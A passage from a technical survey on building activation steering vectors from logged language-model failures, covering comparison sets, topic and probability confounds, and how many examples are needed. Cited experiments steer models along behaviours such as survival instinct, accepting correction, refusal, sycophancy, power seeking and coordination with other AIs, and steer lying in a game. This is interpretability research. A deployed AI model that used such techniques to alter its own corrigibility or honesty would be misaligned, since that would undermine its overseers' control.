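The weights given to the eleven measures hardly affect this conclusion. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger, no method beat prompting on both effect and damage. When a few measures received nearly all the weight, the shares fell to 89% and 92%.

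An average over eleven measures can hide a serious loss. If steering lowered a model's relevance score by a fifth of the scale and changed nothing else, the average loss would be only 0.2/11, or about 0.02. For a failure log, it makes sense to check separately whatever the application depends on. An instruction is also worth trying before any vector, although an instruction to mention baseball is easier to follow than one not to invent references, since the model may be unable to identify which references are invented.

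### Vector length in multiple-choice tests

Im and Li's comparison gives the clearest support for the mean difference. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat with directions built from written answer pairs about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests, seeking wealth and accepting correction. For each method, they chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 on validation questions and then tested it on others. The mean difference did best on every behaviour. On average, the model chose the desired answer 75% of the time with the mean difference, 57% with classifier weights and 53% with the first principal component of the differences.

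For the behaviour they plotted, accepting correction, the classifier's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean difference but was much shorter. They set its length to the standard deviation of the activations along it, as Li and colleagues did. The multiplier couldn't go above 3, so the classifier's vector may have done worse partly because the steering was too weak. A wider range of multipliers would show how much of the 18-point gap is due to direction.

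The order was less clear when the model answered in its own words. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the table shows how much higher the rating was with the vector added than with it subtracted.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing in Newcomb's problem, a decision puzzle | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Survival instinct | 0.89 | 1.46 |
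| Self-awareness | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Wealth seeking | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | −0.10 |

The mean difference did better on four behaviours, but the classifier had a higher average (1.65 compared with 1.09), mostly because of its large effect on accepting correction. Im and Li used a multiplier of 1 in both directions here, so neither method was tested at its best strength. Logged failures are usually free text, so this mixed result is more relevant to them than the clear one on multiple-choice questions.

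### Formats and correct answers

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) tested steering toward concepts and styles, which show up directly in the text, and toward success at a task, which depends on everything the model does along the way. Xie built the vectors by comparing activations on prompts with and without an instruction or, for mathematics, with and without worked examples. Xie did not use model failures to build them. To select SAE features from the same prompts, Xie listed the most active features at the last token when the instruction or examples were present, then removed those that were also among the most active without them.

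| Target and model | Mean difference | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format, Gemma-2-9B | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| Lower case, Gemma-2-9B | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Upper case, Gemma-2-9B | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K mathematics, Gemma-2-2B | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| GSM8K mathematics, Gemma-2-9B | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| SVAMP mathematics, Gemma-2-9B | 56.0% | 70.8% |

The SAE feature did better than the mean difference in seven of eight comparisons, across four sets of mathematics problems and two models. On SVAMP, the mean difference lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy below its unsteered 64.7%. The mean difference was far better at producing JSON, a structured data format. The SAE result on that task depended heavily on which feature Xie picked. Three candidates with labels related to JSON scored 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%.

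The mathematics results are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem, because the vectors acted mainly on how an answer began. For these problems, Xie made the push strong at the start of the answer and let it fade over the next eight or nine tokens, since a constant push with an SAE feature made the model repeat one word. The mean difference made Gemma-2-9B start with "First", and adding that word to the prompt gave 58.2% on GSM8K, almost the same as steering. In the smaller model, adding "Since" gave 18.4%, compared with 18.9% for the SAE feature. Much of the difference between the two constructions therefore came from the opening word each one produced. When a steering vector reduces logged failures, it is worth checking whether a fixed opening phrase does the same.

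## What should each failure be compared with?

Whichever construction one uses, a steering vector can pick up anything that differs on average between the failure set and the comparison set, including accidental differences such as an opening word. The choice of comparison set therefore largely determines what the vector represents.

Suppose a user writes "Recommend an article on medieval guild courts. I need the full citation," and the model invents an article. One could compare that answer with any of these:

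| Comparison | In the example | What stays the same | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good resample | The model answers again and names a real article | Prompt, author | Length and tone of the answer |
| Corrected rewrite | An editor or another model puts in a real article | Prompt, most of the wording | Author |
| Trigger removed | The model answers the request without the demand for a full citation | Subject, author | The demand itself |
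| Opposite instructions | The model answers once when told to be accurate and once when told to make things up | Request, author | The instruction |
| Another answer option | The model reads the request followed by a real article from a list | Prompt, format | How probable the model finds each option |
| Unmatched pool | The model's real citations in answer to other requests | Author | Subject, difficulty, length |

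### Asking the model again

Resampling the same prompt until the model succeeds is usually the best place to start. The failed and successful answers then come from the same model and prompt, so they don't differ in subject. It can take many attempts, though. If the model names a real article 5% of the time, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

Prompts on which the model never succeeds drop out of the comparison. The vector then comes only from failures that the model sometimes avoids, and it may do little to prevent the others. A good answer can either name a real article or admit that the model doesn't know one. A vector built from admissions will probably make the model decline more often, without helping it recall anything, so it makes sense to build a separate vector for each kind of answer.

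### Text that the model didn't write

A corrected rewrite is available for every failure, including those on prompts where the model never succeeds. But if another model writes all the corrected answers, the vector also captures the difference between the two models' styles. Changing only the citation, rather than rewriting the whole answer, keeps that difference small.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, avoid the problem by rewriting both sides of the comparison. The model to be steered answers a question, and a stronger model then rewrites that answer twice, once towards the desired behaviour and once away from it. Because the stronger model writes both versions, most of its style cancels in the subtraction. They used 200 pairs per behaviour to build vectors for behaviours such as verbosity and the level of expertise in an explanation. They used a second model because the original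 one may not reliably produce clearly different versions by itself.

Rewriting both sides has a drawback for a failure log, because the failure used to build the vector is no longer the text the model produced when it went wrong. Rewriting also works better for a style than for an error. A stronger model can make an answer longer or shorter, but when it copies out an invented citation, the steered model only reads the citation and doesn't invent it.

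Little work has tested whether on-policy text gives better steering vectors than written text. Some indirect evidence comes from robots. Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026), in *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, trained small networks to predict success from a robot's own successful and failed runs, then used the predictions to choose or adjust its movements. They found it was important that the runs came from the robot model being steered. One reason they give is that data collected by people may not cover the mistakes a particular model makes. Their method doesn't add anything to activations, so this is an analogy at best. But the same reason applies to language models, because someone who writes examples of invented citations has to guess what the model's inventions look like.

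### Changing the prompt

Removing the trigger helps when something in the prompt seems to have set off the failure. Because the two prompts differ, one can also record activations at the last token of the prompt. But the vector also represents the trigger. In the example, it would partly mean "the user wants a full citation", and steering away from that could make the model withhold real citations too.

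Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied a failure of this type. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a user remark that suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. They kept only the cases where the model gave in, 512 for each of two models, and used them to find 1,000 weights to set to zero. To protect other abilities, they also used examples of ordinary factual answers and instruction following, but none where the model rightly accepted a correction.

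The models then gave in to users less often. But they also became less willing to accept claims from experts, reference works and tools, even when those claims were correct and the model's first answer was wrong. This experiment changed weights instead of activations. In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues tried both activation steering and instructions against sycophancy on two open models. The more a method reduced agreement with users, the more it reduced agreement with reliable sources (correlation 0.90).

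A better comparison would pair each failure with good outputs that followed the same trigger. For sycophancy, these could include cases where the model rightly changed its answer after a correction. For invented citations, they could be answers to other demands for full citations in which the model named a real article. This reintroduces differences in subject between the failures and the good outputs, which then need balancing.

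The most common way to get on-policy text on both sides is to give the model contrasting instructions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, each honesty scenario gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about the mistake. The two prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect, which controls very well for the subject and the facts.

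Some evidence suggests that the honesty direction represents more than obeying an instruction to lie. It also worked in Among Us, a game in which models tend to lie to win. When steering made the two impostors more honest, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to as much as 95%. The direction may not work as well on invented citations, because inventing a citation while trying to help is less like an instructed lie than lying in a game is.

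Some methods use only activations from before the model answers. Ong and colleagues put one prompt into a shared template twice, once with the behaviour expressed and once with it suppressed, and took the activation at the last prompt token. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in whether the prompt calls the model honest or dishonest. The two activations are about 95% the same, although the answers that would follow are quite different. These methods don't require anyone to label answers, but they also use nothing from a failure log to build the vector.

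If a logged prompt never yields a real citation, one can rerun it with an added instruction to cite only works that exist, keep the good answers, then put them after the original prompt and record the activations. Zhang and colleagues record activations this way for their rewrites. The instruction is then absent from the text on both sides of the comparison, though the answers may still show its influence, for example by being more cautious.

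### How a difference in subject gets into the vector

An unmatched pool is the easiest comparison set to collect, and it lets in the most. Suppose 80% of the failures concern code but only 20% of the good outputs do. Let t be the average change in an activation when the subject is code, and assume that it is the same for good and bad outputs. Let g and f be what the good outputs and the failures would average without any code. Then

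mean(good) = g + 0.2t

mean(failures) = f + 0.8t

v = mean(good) − mean(failures) = (g − f) − 0.6t

The vector contains −0.6 times the code-topic vector t, so adding it pushes the model away from code. This topic part can easily be larger than the rest of the vector. If t has length 10 and g − f has length 2 at right angles to it, the topic part has length 6 and accounts for 90% of the vector's squared length. Collecting more outputs with the same mix of topics doesn't help, because the 0.6 depends on the mix and not on the number of outputs.

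Drawing pairs at random doesn't remove the skew either. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) formed 128 pairs by randomly matching unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated or sycophantic texts with acceptable ones. If half of each pool concerned code, random draws of that size would typically leave the two shares about 6 percentage points apart, far less than the 60 points in the example. But if the pools themselves differ by 60 points, the random pairs will too. For two of the four concepts, the source data came in pairs that shared a question, and the researchers split these up first, which replaced an exact match on subject with an approximate one.

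*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures the damage from a skewed mix of topics. The researchers used ten written concepts from AxBench, not logged failures. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one topic. Their basic vector for a concept was its average activation minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. The table shows steering scores on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

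| Data and method | Score |
|---|---|
| Natural mix, basic vector | 0.565 |
| Skewed mix, basic vector | 0.306 |
| Skewed mix, topic direction removed | 0.583 |
| Skewed mix, projection without topic labels | 0.543 |

The skew cut the basic vector's score by 46%. The vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so the topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Removing the topic direction raised the score to slightly above the basic vector's score on the natural mix, perhaps because that mix wasn't perfectly balanced either.

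The experiment planted one large confound and then removed it. A real log may contain several smaller confounds that overlap, and nobody will have labelled them all.

### Balancing, matching and projecting

Balancing means comparing like with like before averaging. With two topics, one computes a difference within each and averages the two:

v = ½ (good code − failed code) + ½ (good other − failed other)

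where each term is a mean. The topic vector now cancels, because each difference involves only one topic. But the smallest groups limit the precision. With 50 failures and 50 good outputs in the proportions above, there are only ten good outputs about code and ten failures about anything else, and each carries as much weight as four outputs from the larger groups.

Balancing also works only for properties that someone has labelled. Comparing answers to the same prompt balances every property of the prompt, including its difficulty, and usually reduces noise. This comparison can't balance properties of the answers, though. If the model's real citations come with a short summary and its invented ones don't, the vector will contain that difference even when the prompts are identical.

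Filtering the pairs can help with this. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) steer models from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". They write pairs of clue lists that share some words, such as "money" and "finance", and differ in others. They then drop pairs whose lists differ by more than two tokens in length and apply several other checks, which leaves about 130 of every 500 pairs. A model can write more pairs to replace those dropped, but at that rate a log of thirty failures would leave about eight. A looser limit on length, or cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one, would keep more pairs.

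Projection removes a known direction from the finished vector. If u is the topic direction scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Projection also removes any useful part that lies along u. Suppose g − f is (1, 2) and t is (10, 0). The skewed vector is (1 − 6, 2) = (−5, 2). Balancing recovers (1, 2), while projection gives (0, 2). The loss is small here, but it would be large if the failure were closely related to the topic, as insecure code is to code.

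The version without topic labels in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* needs several classes of data. For each class c, it computes

S_c = Σ_c + δ_c δ_cᵀ

where Σ_c is the covariance within the class and δ_c is the distance and direction of the class's average from the mean of all the averages. It then takes S for the target class, subtracts r times the average S of the other classes, and keeps the directions with the largest remaining values. A topic that varies in every class mostly cancels, whereas something specific to the target class survives. On the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction, and it kept 88% of the score that the same method reached on the natural mix.

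This doesn't carry over directly to a log with only two sets. The averages of the failures and the good outputs then lie at equal distances on opposite sides of their midpoint, so δδᵀ is the same for both. With r = 1, which the researchers suggest as a default, the two terms cancel and leave

Σ_good − Σ_failures

The method would then choose directions by the spread within each set, ignoring how the sets' averages differ. It is better suited to a log already sorted into several kinds of failure, or to one supplemented with other sets of outputs. With only two sets, balancing or resampling is simpler.

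### When the wrong answer is the likelier one

Even when the prompts are matched, the probability of the answers is a further confound. A model often gives a wrong answer because it assigns that answer a higher probability than the right one. In a log of such failures, the good answers are both more correct and less probable than the bad ones, and a vector built from the contrast may represent either difference.

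In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that directions which seem to represent correctness, safety or bias mostly track how much probability the model gives an answer. They group all texts that give the same answer into an "answer basin" and add up their probabilities, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together.

A simple model shows what this would do to a mean difference. Suppose that being correct adds a vector q to the activation after an answer, and that the answer's log-probability adds a multiple of another vector p. For each pair,

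good − failure = q + ln(P_good / P_bad) p

If the model gives the invented article a probability of 0.6 and the real one 0.3, the difference is q − 0.69p, which favours improbable answers as well as correct ones. If the labels stay the same but the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, the difference is q + 2.08p, which favours probable answers. If q is small, as the hypothesis implies, the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

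Yu and colleagues found this pattern in three sets of multiple-choice questions, on science, social bias and safety. They picked 80 questions for which the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability than a wrong one, and 80 for which it did the reverse. For each group, they subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers and averaged the differences to get one vector. When projected onto a plane, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

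The projection may exaggerate the reversal. The plane comes from a principal component analysis of both groups' differences. This method favours axes along which the differences vary, so it can hide what they have in common. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but they look exactly opposite if only the second coordinate is plotted. The two groups also contain different questions. The ones a model gets confidently wrong may be trick questions or concern particular subjects, so the groups may differ in more than probability.

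Their experiments with linear probes are harder to explain that way. In one, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which answer the model gave a higher probability. The probes never received correctness labels, but on held-out science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored the correct answer highest 78% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token was right only 50% of the time. So a direction that has learned only about probability can look like a correctness detector, as long as the model usually gives the right answer the highest probability.

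In another experiment, the probes did learn from labels of correct and wrong answers. They beat the log-probability baseline in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets when the correct answers in training were more probable than the wrong ones, and fell below it in all twelve when the wrong answers were more probable.

Yu and colleagues then tested steering in Gemma-3-4B on the bias and safety questions. For each dataset they built one vector, correct minus wrong, and always added it with a positive strength. The vector favoured whichever answer was already more probable, so it strengthened the model's errors as well as its correct answers.

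A vector built from ordinary right and wrong answers may not fix failures, because it could make the model more confident in the answers it already gives, including the wrong ones. A vector built only from confident failures may instead push the model towards improbable answers in general, including on questions it would have answered correctly.

The evidence still has limits. The models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and most experiments used fixed lists of answers. The steering test used one 4-billion-parameter model and measured changes in probability, which may not change the model's answer. It is also less clear what counts as one answer in free text. A model may give each of hundreds of invented articles a lower probability than the one real article it knows, but still be more likely to invent an article than to name the real one.

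Resampling gives a rough measure of the problem. If 18 of 20 answers to a prompt contain a real citation, the logged failure was an unlucky draw, but if only two do, the model tends to invent citations. One can build a vector from each of these two groups of prompts and compare them. A strongly negative cosine would suggest that probability dominates. Averaging pairs from both groups, weighted so that the log-probability ratios sum to zero, would cancel p in the simple model and leave q. If little is left, the labels probably never had a separate direction.

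Probability can also affect contrasts between different prompts. Linear probes at the last token of a prompt predicted which of two questions the model would answer more consistently, with 63–78% accuracy across four models and three tasks. A vector built by comparing prompts that led to failures with prompts that didn't may therefore represent how consistently the model would answer. That isn't the same as a direction for fabrication, but it might still be useful for invented citations, since a signal of the model's own uncertainty could give it more information than a general warning.

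### Vectors from questions the model got wrong

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, built vectors from models' actual mistakes and tried three comparisons. They ran three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on the training questions of 15 benchmarks for bias, morality and alignment, and sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly. They then took mean differences at the last token of these texts:

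- **Questions only:** the questions that the model got right, with all their answer options, minus those it got wrong. Neither side includes the model's answer.
- **All answers:** the questions that the model got right, with its answers, minus those it got wrong, with its answers.
- **Wrong only:** the questions that the model got wrong, with the correct answer, minus the same questions with the model's wrong answer.

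Only the last version holds the question constant. It is the "another answer option" comparison from the table at the start, applied to real errors. The other two use unmatched pools, so their directions can also reflect any difference between easy and hard questions.

In one experiment, Cui and Chen put ten of the model's earlier mistakes into the prompt as examples, then built vectors from the errors that remained. The table shows how much each vector added to accuracy on new questions from the same benchmarks.

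| Comparison | Bias | Morality | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 2.4% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| All answers | 3.0% | 3.9% | 16.1% |
| Wrong only | 3.2% | 4.3% | 16.7% |

The matched comparison was best in two of the three areas, but only slightly better than the unmatched version with answers. When the examples were left out of the prompt, the matched comparison was again best on bias, while the questions-only version was best on morality. The two versions with answers beat the questions-only version on 13 of the 15 benchmarks.

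The questions-only vector surprisingly works, even though it contains no information about what a right or wrong answer looks like. This may be because the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the same features separate hard questions from easy ones in both sets. A vector that represents this difference can then improve the score. The same vector might do nothing on a log with a different mix of subjects, so the small gap between matched and unmatched comparisons is weak evidence that matching doesn't matter.

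The wrong-only results also bear on Yu and colleagues' hypothesis. Cui and Chen's models always produced the most probable next token, so the wrong answer was probably the more likely one in most of these pairs. Accuracy rose, though a vector that only favoured less probable answers might be expected to spoil right answers as readily as it corrected wrong ones. Either the vector also contains something about correctness, or the models assigned lower probability to their wrong answers than to their right ones, so that moderate steering changed more of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

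None of the three comparisons produced vectors that reliably improved answers to science questions or law-school admission tests, so the vectors, like Cho and colleagues' SAE features, don't seem to supply missing knowledge. They still helped on the bias questions when Cui and Chen removed the answer options and had GPT-4o grade free answers, a format closer to that of most logged failures.

### Seven prompt formats

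Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of presenting the same written questions to Llama 2 7B Chat. The text could end with the answer letter already filled in, begin with an instruction for or against the behaviour, or include five worked examples that did or didn't show the behaviour. The seven formats cover every combination of one or more of these elements, since without any of them both sides of the comparison would be identical. For each format, they computed a mean difference vector on each of 36 datasets, using 250 questions per dataset, and tested all the vectors on plain questions.

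Every format had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. Steering moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions the wrong way, depending on the format. Results varied far more between datasets than between formats.

Two formats applied to the same questions often gave very different vectors, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The most similar vectors came from formats that filled in the answer letter and added an instruction, examples or both. The largest differences were between vectors from texts with the letter filled in and vectors from texts without it. Braun and colleagues suggest that a model about to choose an answer does different work from a model that has just read one.

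Vectors that are nearly perpendicular can steer equally well. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, but if only the first number affects the behaviour, they have the same effect on it. The other numbers may do nothing, or they may change the output in ways that a multiple-choice score doesn't measure.

The comparison set may still matter despite this result. All seven formats used the same questions on both sides, which balanced the subject from the start. The formats differed in how the model encountered the good and bad answers, a much smaller change than replacing answers to the same prompt with an unmatched pool from a log.

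## How many failure examples are needed?

A well-chosen comparison set removes systematic differences between failures and good outputs. Chance differences remain, because any ten failures will have a slightly different average activation from the next ten. In most studies that varied the amount of data, mean differences improved little beyond 50 to 150 examples of each kind, and about twenty failures were enough for Llama's derailed answers. The number needed for a particular log depends on how noisy its activations are, which one can estimate from the log.

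### How noise turns the vector

Let S be the total within-class variance, meaning the variance inside a set summed over all the numbers in an activation, and suppose that it is the same for failures and good outputs. The average of n_f failures then misses its true value by a random error with an expected squared length of S/n_f. For n_g good outputs the figure is S/n_g, and subtracting one average from the other adds the two together. In thousands of dimensions, an error spread over many of them is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. By Pythagoras, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is therefore about

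1/√(1 + s(1/n_f + 1/n_g))

where s is S divided by the squared length of the true mean difference. With s = 10, this gives:

| Failures | Good outputs | Cosine with true direction | Length of noise ÷ length of true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

With ten examples in each set, the unscaled vector on average moves an activation the right distance along the true direction, but it also moves the activation 1.4 times as far in directions unrelated to the failure. Good outputs are usually plentiful, but using five for every failure already gives most of the gain they can provide, so improving the vector much further requires more failures.

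The formula is less reliable if most of the noise lies along a few axes, such as the subject of the prompt. The cosine can then vary a lot from one log to the next.

### What a pair is worth

Pairing helps more than collecting extra good outputs. If the two activations in each pair have a correlation of ρ, the noise term in the formula becomes

2(1 − ρ)s/n

for n pairs. Without pairing, n examples per set give 2s/n. At a correlation of 0.8, the term for ten pairs is 0.04s, the same as for 50 unpaired examples in each set. The cosine is then 0.85, compared with 0.71 for ten failures and an unlimited number of unrelated good outputs.

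Resampling each prompt until the model has given several good answers helps a little more. With k good answers for each failure, the noise term is (1 − ρ)(1 + 1/k)s/n, so five good answers for each of the ten failures raise the cosine from 0.85 to 0.90. The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, and it will probably be lower where two answers to the same prompt have little in common.

### Estimating the noise in a log

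Nobody knows s in advance, but one can estimate the vector's accuracy by splitting the log in half at random, computing a vector from each half, and taking the cosine c between the two. If they differ only because of noise, each has a cosine of about √c with the direction that unlimited data would give. The vector from the whole log has a cosine of about √(2c/(1 + c)) with that direction.

Jalal-Kamali's two directions for derailed answers, each built from half of the 100 prompts, had a cosine of 0.82 with each other. Each therefore had a cosine of about 0.91 with the underlying direction, and a vector from all 100 prompts would have reached about 0.95. Each half contained roughly 21 derailed prompts and 29 others, which implies an s of about 2.7. About twenty failures were enough to get this close because the contrast was much cleaner than the one in the table above. Something similar may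 explain how Lei and colleagues could steer a robot with at most ten failures and ten successes per task.

With complete pairs, the individual differences provide another check. If a typical difference has cosine *a* with the true direction, averaging *n* differences gives a vector whose cosine with that direction is about 1/√(1 + *t*/*n*), where *t* = 1/*a*² − 1. Ten pairs therefore give a cosine of about 0.88 when *a* = 0.5 (*t* = 3), but only about 0.54 when *a* = 0.2 (*t* = 24). Each difference should be compared with the average of the others, because even ten differences of pure noise have cosines of about 0.32 with their own mean.

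### When the direction stops changing

Braun measured how quickly the mean difference stabilizes as pairs are added, using his 36 datasets of written questions. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. On most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

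These figures are slightly too high because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which is itself noisy. Correcting for both with the formula for pairs lowers 0.90 to about 0.87 and 0.95 to about 0.93. The corrected figures imply that t is below about 25 on most of the datasets, so on those, 30 pairs would give a cosine of at least 0.74 and 10 pairs at least 0.53.

Steering worked best on the datasets whose vectors settled fastest. Both happen because the differences agree with one another, which makes t small. If a log's vector is still changing direction after a hundred pairs, sorting the failures by cause may therefore help more than adding another hundred pairs.

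### When the behaviour stops improving

A direction can be good enough to steer with even if adding more examples would still change it. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) used written questions to build vectors for personality traits, political bias, honesty, power seeking and similar targets. On held-out questions of the same type, vectors from 160 pairs steered Llama 3 almost exactly as well as vectors from the full set, which was five times as large. The results began to converge at 80 to 100 pairs.

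They also measured how much steering with the vectors at a strength of 2 lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows the average change from the unsteered model's score.

| Pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 13 | +3.6% | −9.3% |
| 34 | +3.4% | −8.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

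Five pairs are enough to remove most of the avoidable damage. The remaining loss of about 8% in the larger model hardly changes between 34 and 89 pairs, so it probably comes from the direction itself or from steering too strongly, rather than from noise.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of pairs for one behaviour, the level of expertise in an explanation. They report the result inconsistently, with the expertise score levelling off after 20–50 pairs in one account and after 100–150 in the other. Their pairs were unusually clean because they kept a pair only if both versions reached the correct answer and a judge model rated them far apart in expertise. An unfiltered log would probably require more pairs.

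The closest evidence for logged failures comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*. They studied pruned reasoning models, which have a share of their weights set to zero to reduce the compute they need. These models often reach the right answer and then keep reasoning in circles until they run out of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues took correct reasoning from the unpruned model, cut it off after the answer had appeared, and had the pruned model continue several times from the same point. Some continuations finished and others ran to the token limit. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation of the unfinished continuations from that of the finished ones at each cut, then averaged the differences across cuts. The failures are real, and they are compared with successes that share the same preceding text.

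Fifty continuations of each kind worked about as well as 100 or the full set in both models tested. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 60% of its weights removed finished 34.2% of its answers to coding problems without steering and 52.9–57.6% with steering, depending on the number of examples. This spread of about five points is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Whether ten or twenty examples would also be enough is unknown.

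### Why the best strength changes with the data

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B from prompts written to bring out each behaviour or its opposite. For one behaviour, a vegan persona, they varied both the number of examples and the steering strength from 1 to 10. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, whereas those from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose, and the text broke down at higher strengths than with small sets. The raw difference between the positive and negative activations also shrank as they added examples.

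The noise formula accounts for both results if the vectors were not rescaled. Noise lengthens a mean difference by a factor of √(1 + s(1/n_f + 1/n_g)). With s = 10, a vector from ten examples per set is 1.7 times as long as the true difference, while one from 200 per set is only 1.05 times as long. The same strength therefore gives a much larger push with the small set, and all of the extra length is noise. Anyone who rebuilds a vector after adding failures to the log should choose the strength again.

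A steering vector's length doesn't indicate how well it will work. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the two sets of examples were and how well steering worked.

### Twenty-four examples

Yang and colleagues reduced the labelled examples per concept from 144 to 72, 36, 12 or 6 and measured how much of its effect each method kept. The mean difference kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few examples. LoRA and several methods that learn a vector by gradient descent needed more data to approach their full effect.

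In a separate test, they drew five random sets of 24 examples for each of 50 concepts and measured how much the results varied between sets. The table shows gains in the overall steering score, which runs from 0 to 2. The spread is the standard deviation across the five sets, averaged over concepts. The full-data gains come from another test, which used different prompts and more randomness in the model's answers.

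| Method | 2B, all 144 | 2B, 24 examples | 2B, spread | 9B, all 144 | 9B, 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mean difference with shuffled labels | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

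In Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference kept about 60% of its full-data gain when built from 24 of the 144 examples. In Gemma-2-2B, it kept only 12%, but the test conditions explain part of that drop. The gain from the SAE feature chosen by its label also fell in the smaller model, from 0.07 to 0.03, even though that method doesn't use the examples. Yang and colleagues also reused the steering strength that worked best with all 144 examples. If Bas and Novak's result holds more generally, that strength was too high for vectors built from 24.

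### Probes and SAE features with little data

In principle, a probe needs more data than a mean difference because it has more to learn. With thirty failures, thirty good outputs and 4,096 numbers per activation, training has to set 4,096 weights and a constant from only 60 labels. Adding a vector perpendicular to all 60 activations to the weights changes none of the scores, and such vectors form a space of at least 4,036 dimensions. Many directions therefore fit the data equally well, and the penalty on large weights determines which one training chooses.

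To cancel noise properly, the probe would also need the within-class covariance, which has about 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate accurately from a log. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes on tens of thousands of activations, and the probes' directions still changed noticeably depending on which questions were left out. A strong penalty avoids much of this problem by pulling the weights towards the mean difference. That may be why the probe in Gemma-2-9B kept 67% of its gain with 24 examples, about the same share as the mean difference kept.

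Choosing an SAE feature could need less data than either, since the examples only have to identify the right entry in a fixed dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has 131,072 features. One fires on every failure and on no good output, and each of the others fires on a random half of the outputs. With ten failures and ten good outputs, an average of 0.7 irrelevant features would match the labels perfectly by chance. With twelve of each, the average drops to 0.05, so about two dozen examples would usually be enough to identify the right feature.

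Real features rarely separate failures from successes that cleanly. If the relevant feature fires on only 60% of failures, many irrelevant features will do as well by chance, and a slightly different log will lead to a different choice. Choosing the wrong feature replaces the whole vector, whereas a few unrepresentative examples only slightly change the direction of a mean difference. In Gemma-2-2B, the gain from the feature chosen by AUROC varied more than twice as much between samples as the gain from the mean difference.

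### Vectors from a single example

Gradient descent can produce a steering vector from one example. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, cite Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) for this result. Instead of averaging activations, the method adjusts the vector step by step until the model's output changes as desired. For a logged failure, one could choose v to make

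log P(good answer | prompt, v) − log P(failure | prompt, v)

as large as possible, with a limit on the length of v.

One example can be enough because an answer of 40 tokens gives 40 predictions to improve, and the gradient accounts for how the later layers use the activation, which an average does not. But the vector can overfit. If the good answer cites a particular article, the easiest way to raise that answer's probability may be to promote the words in the article's title. The resulting vector would correct the logged failure without helping on new ones.

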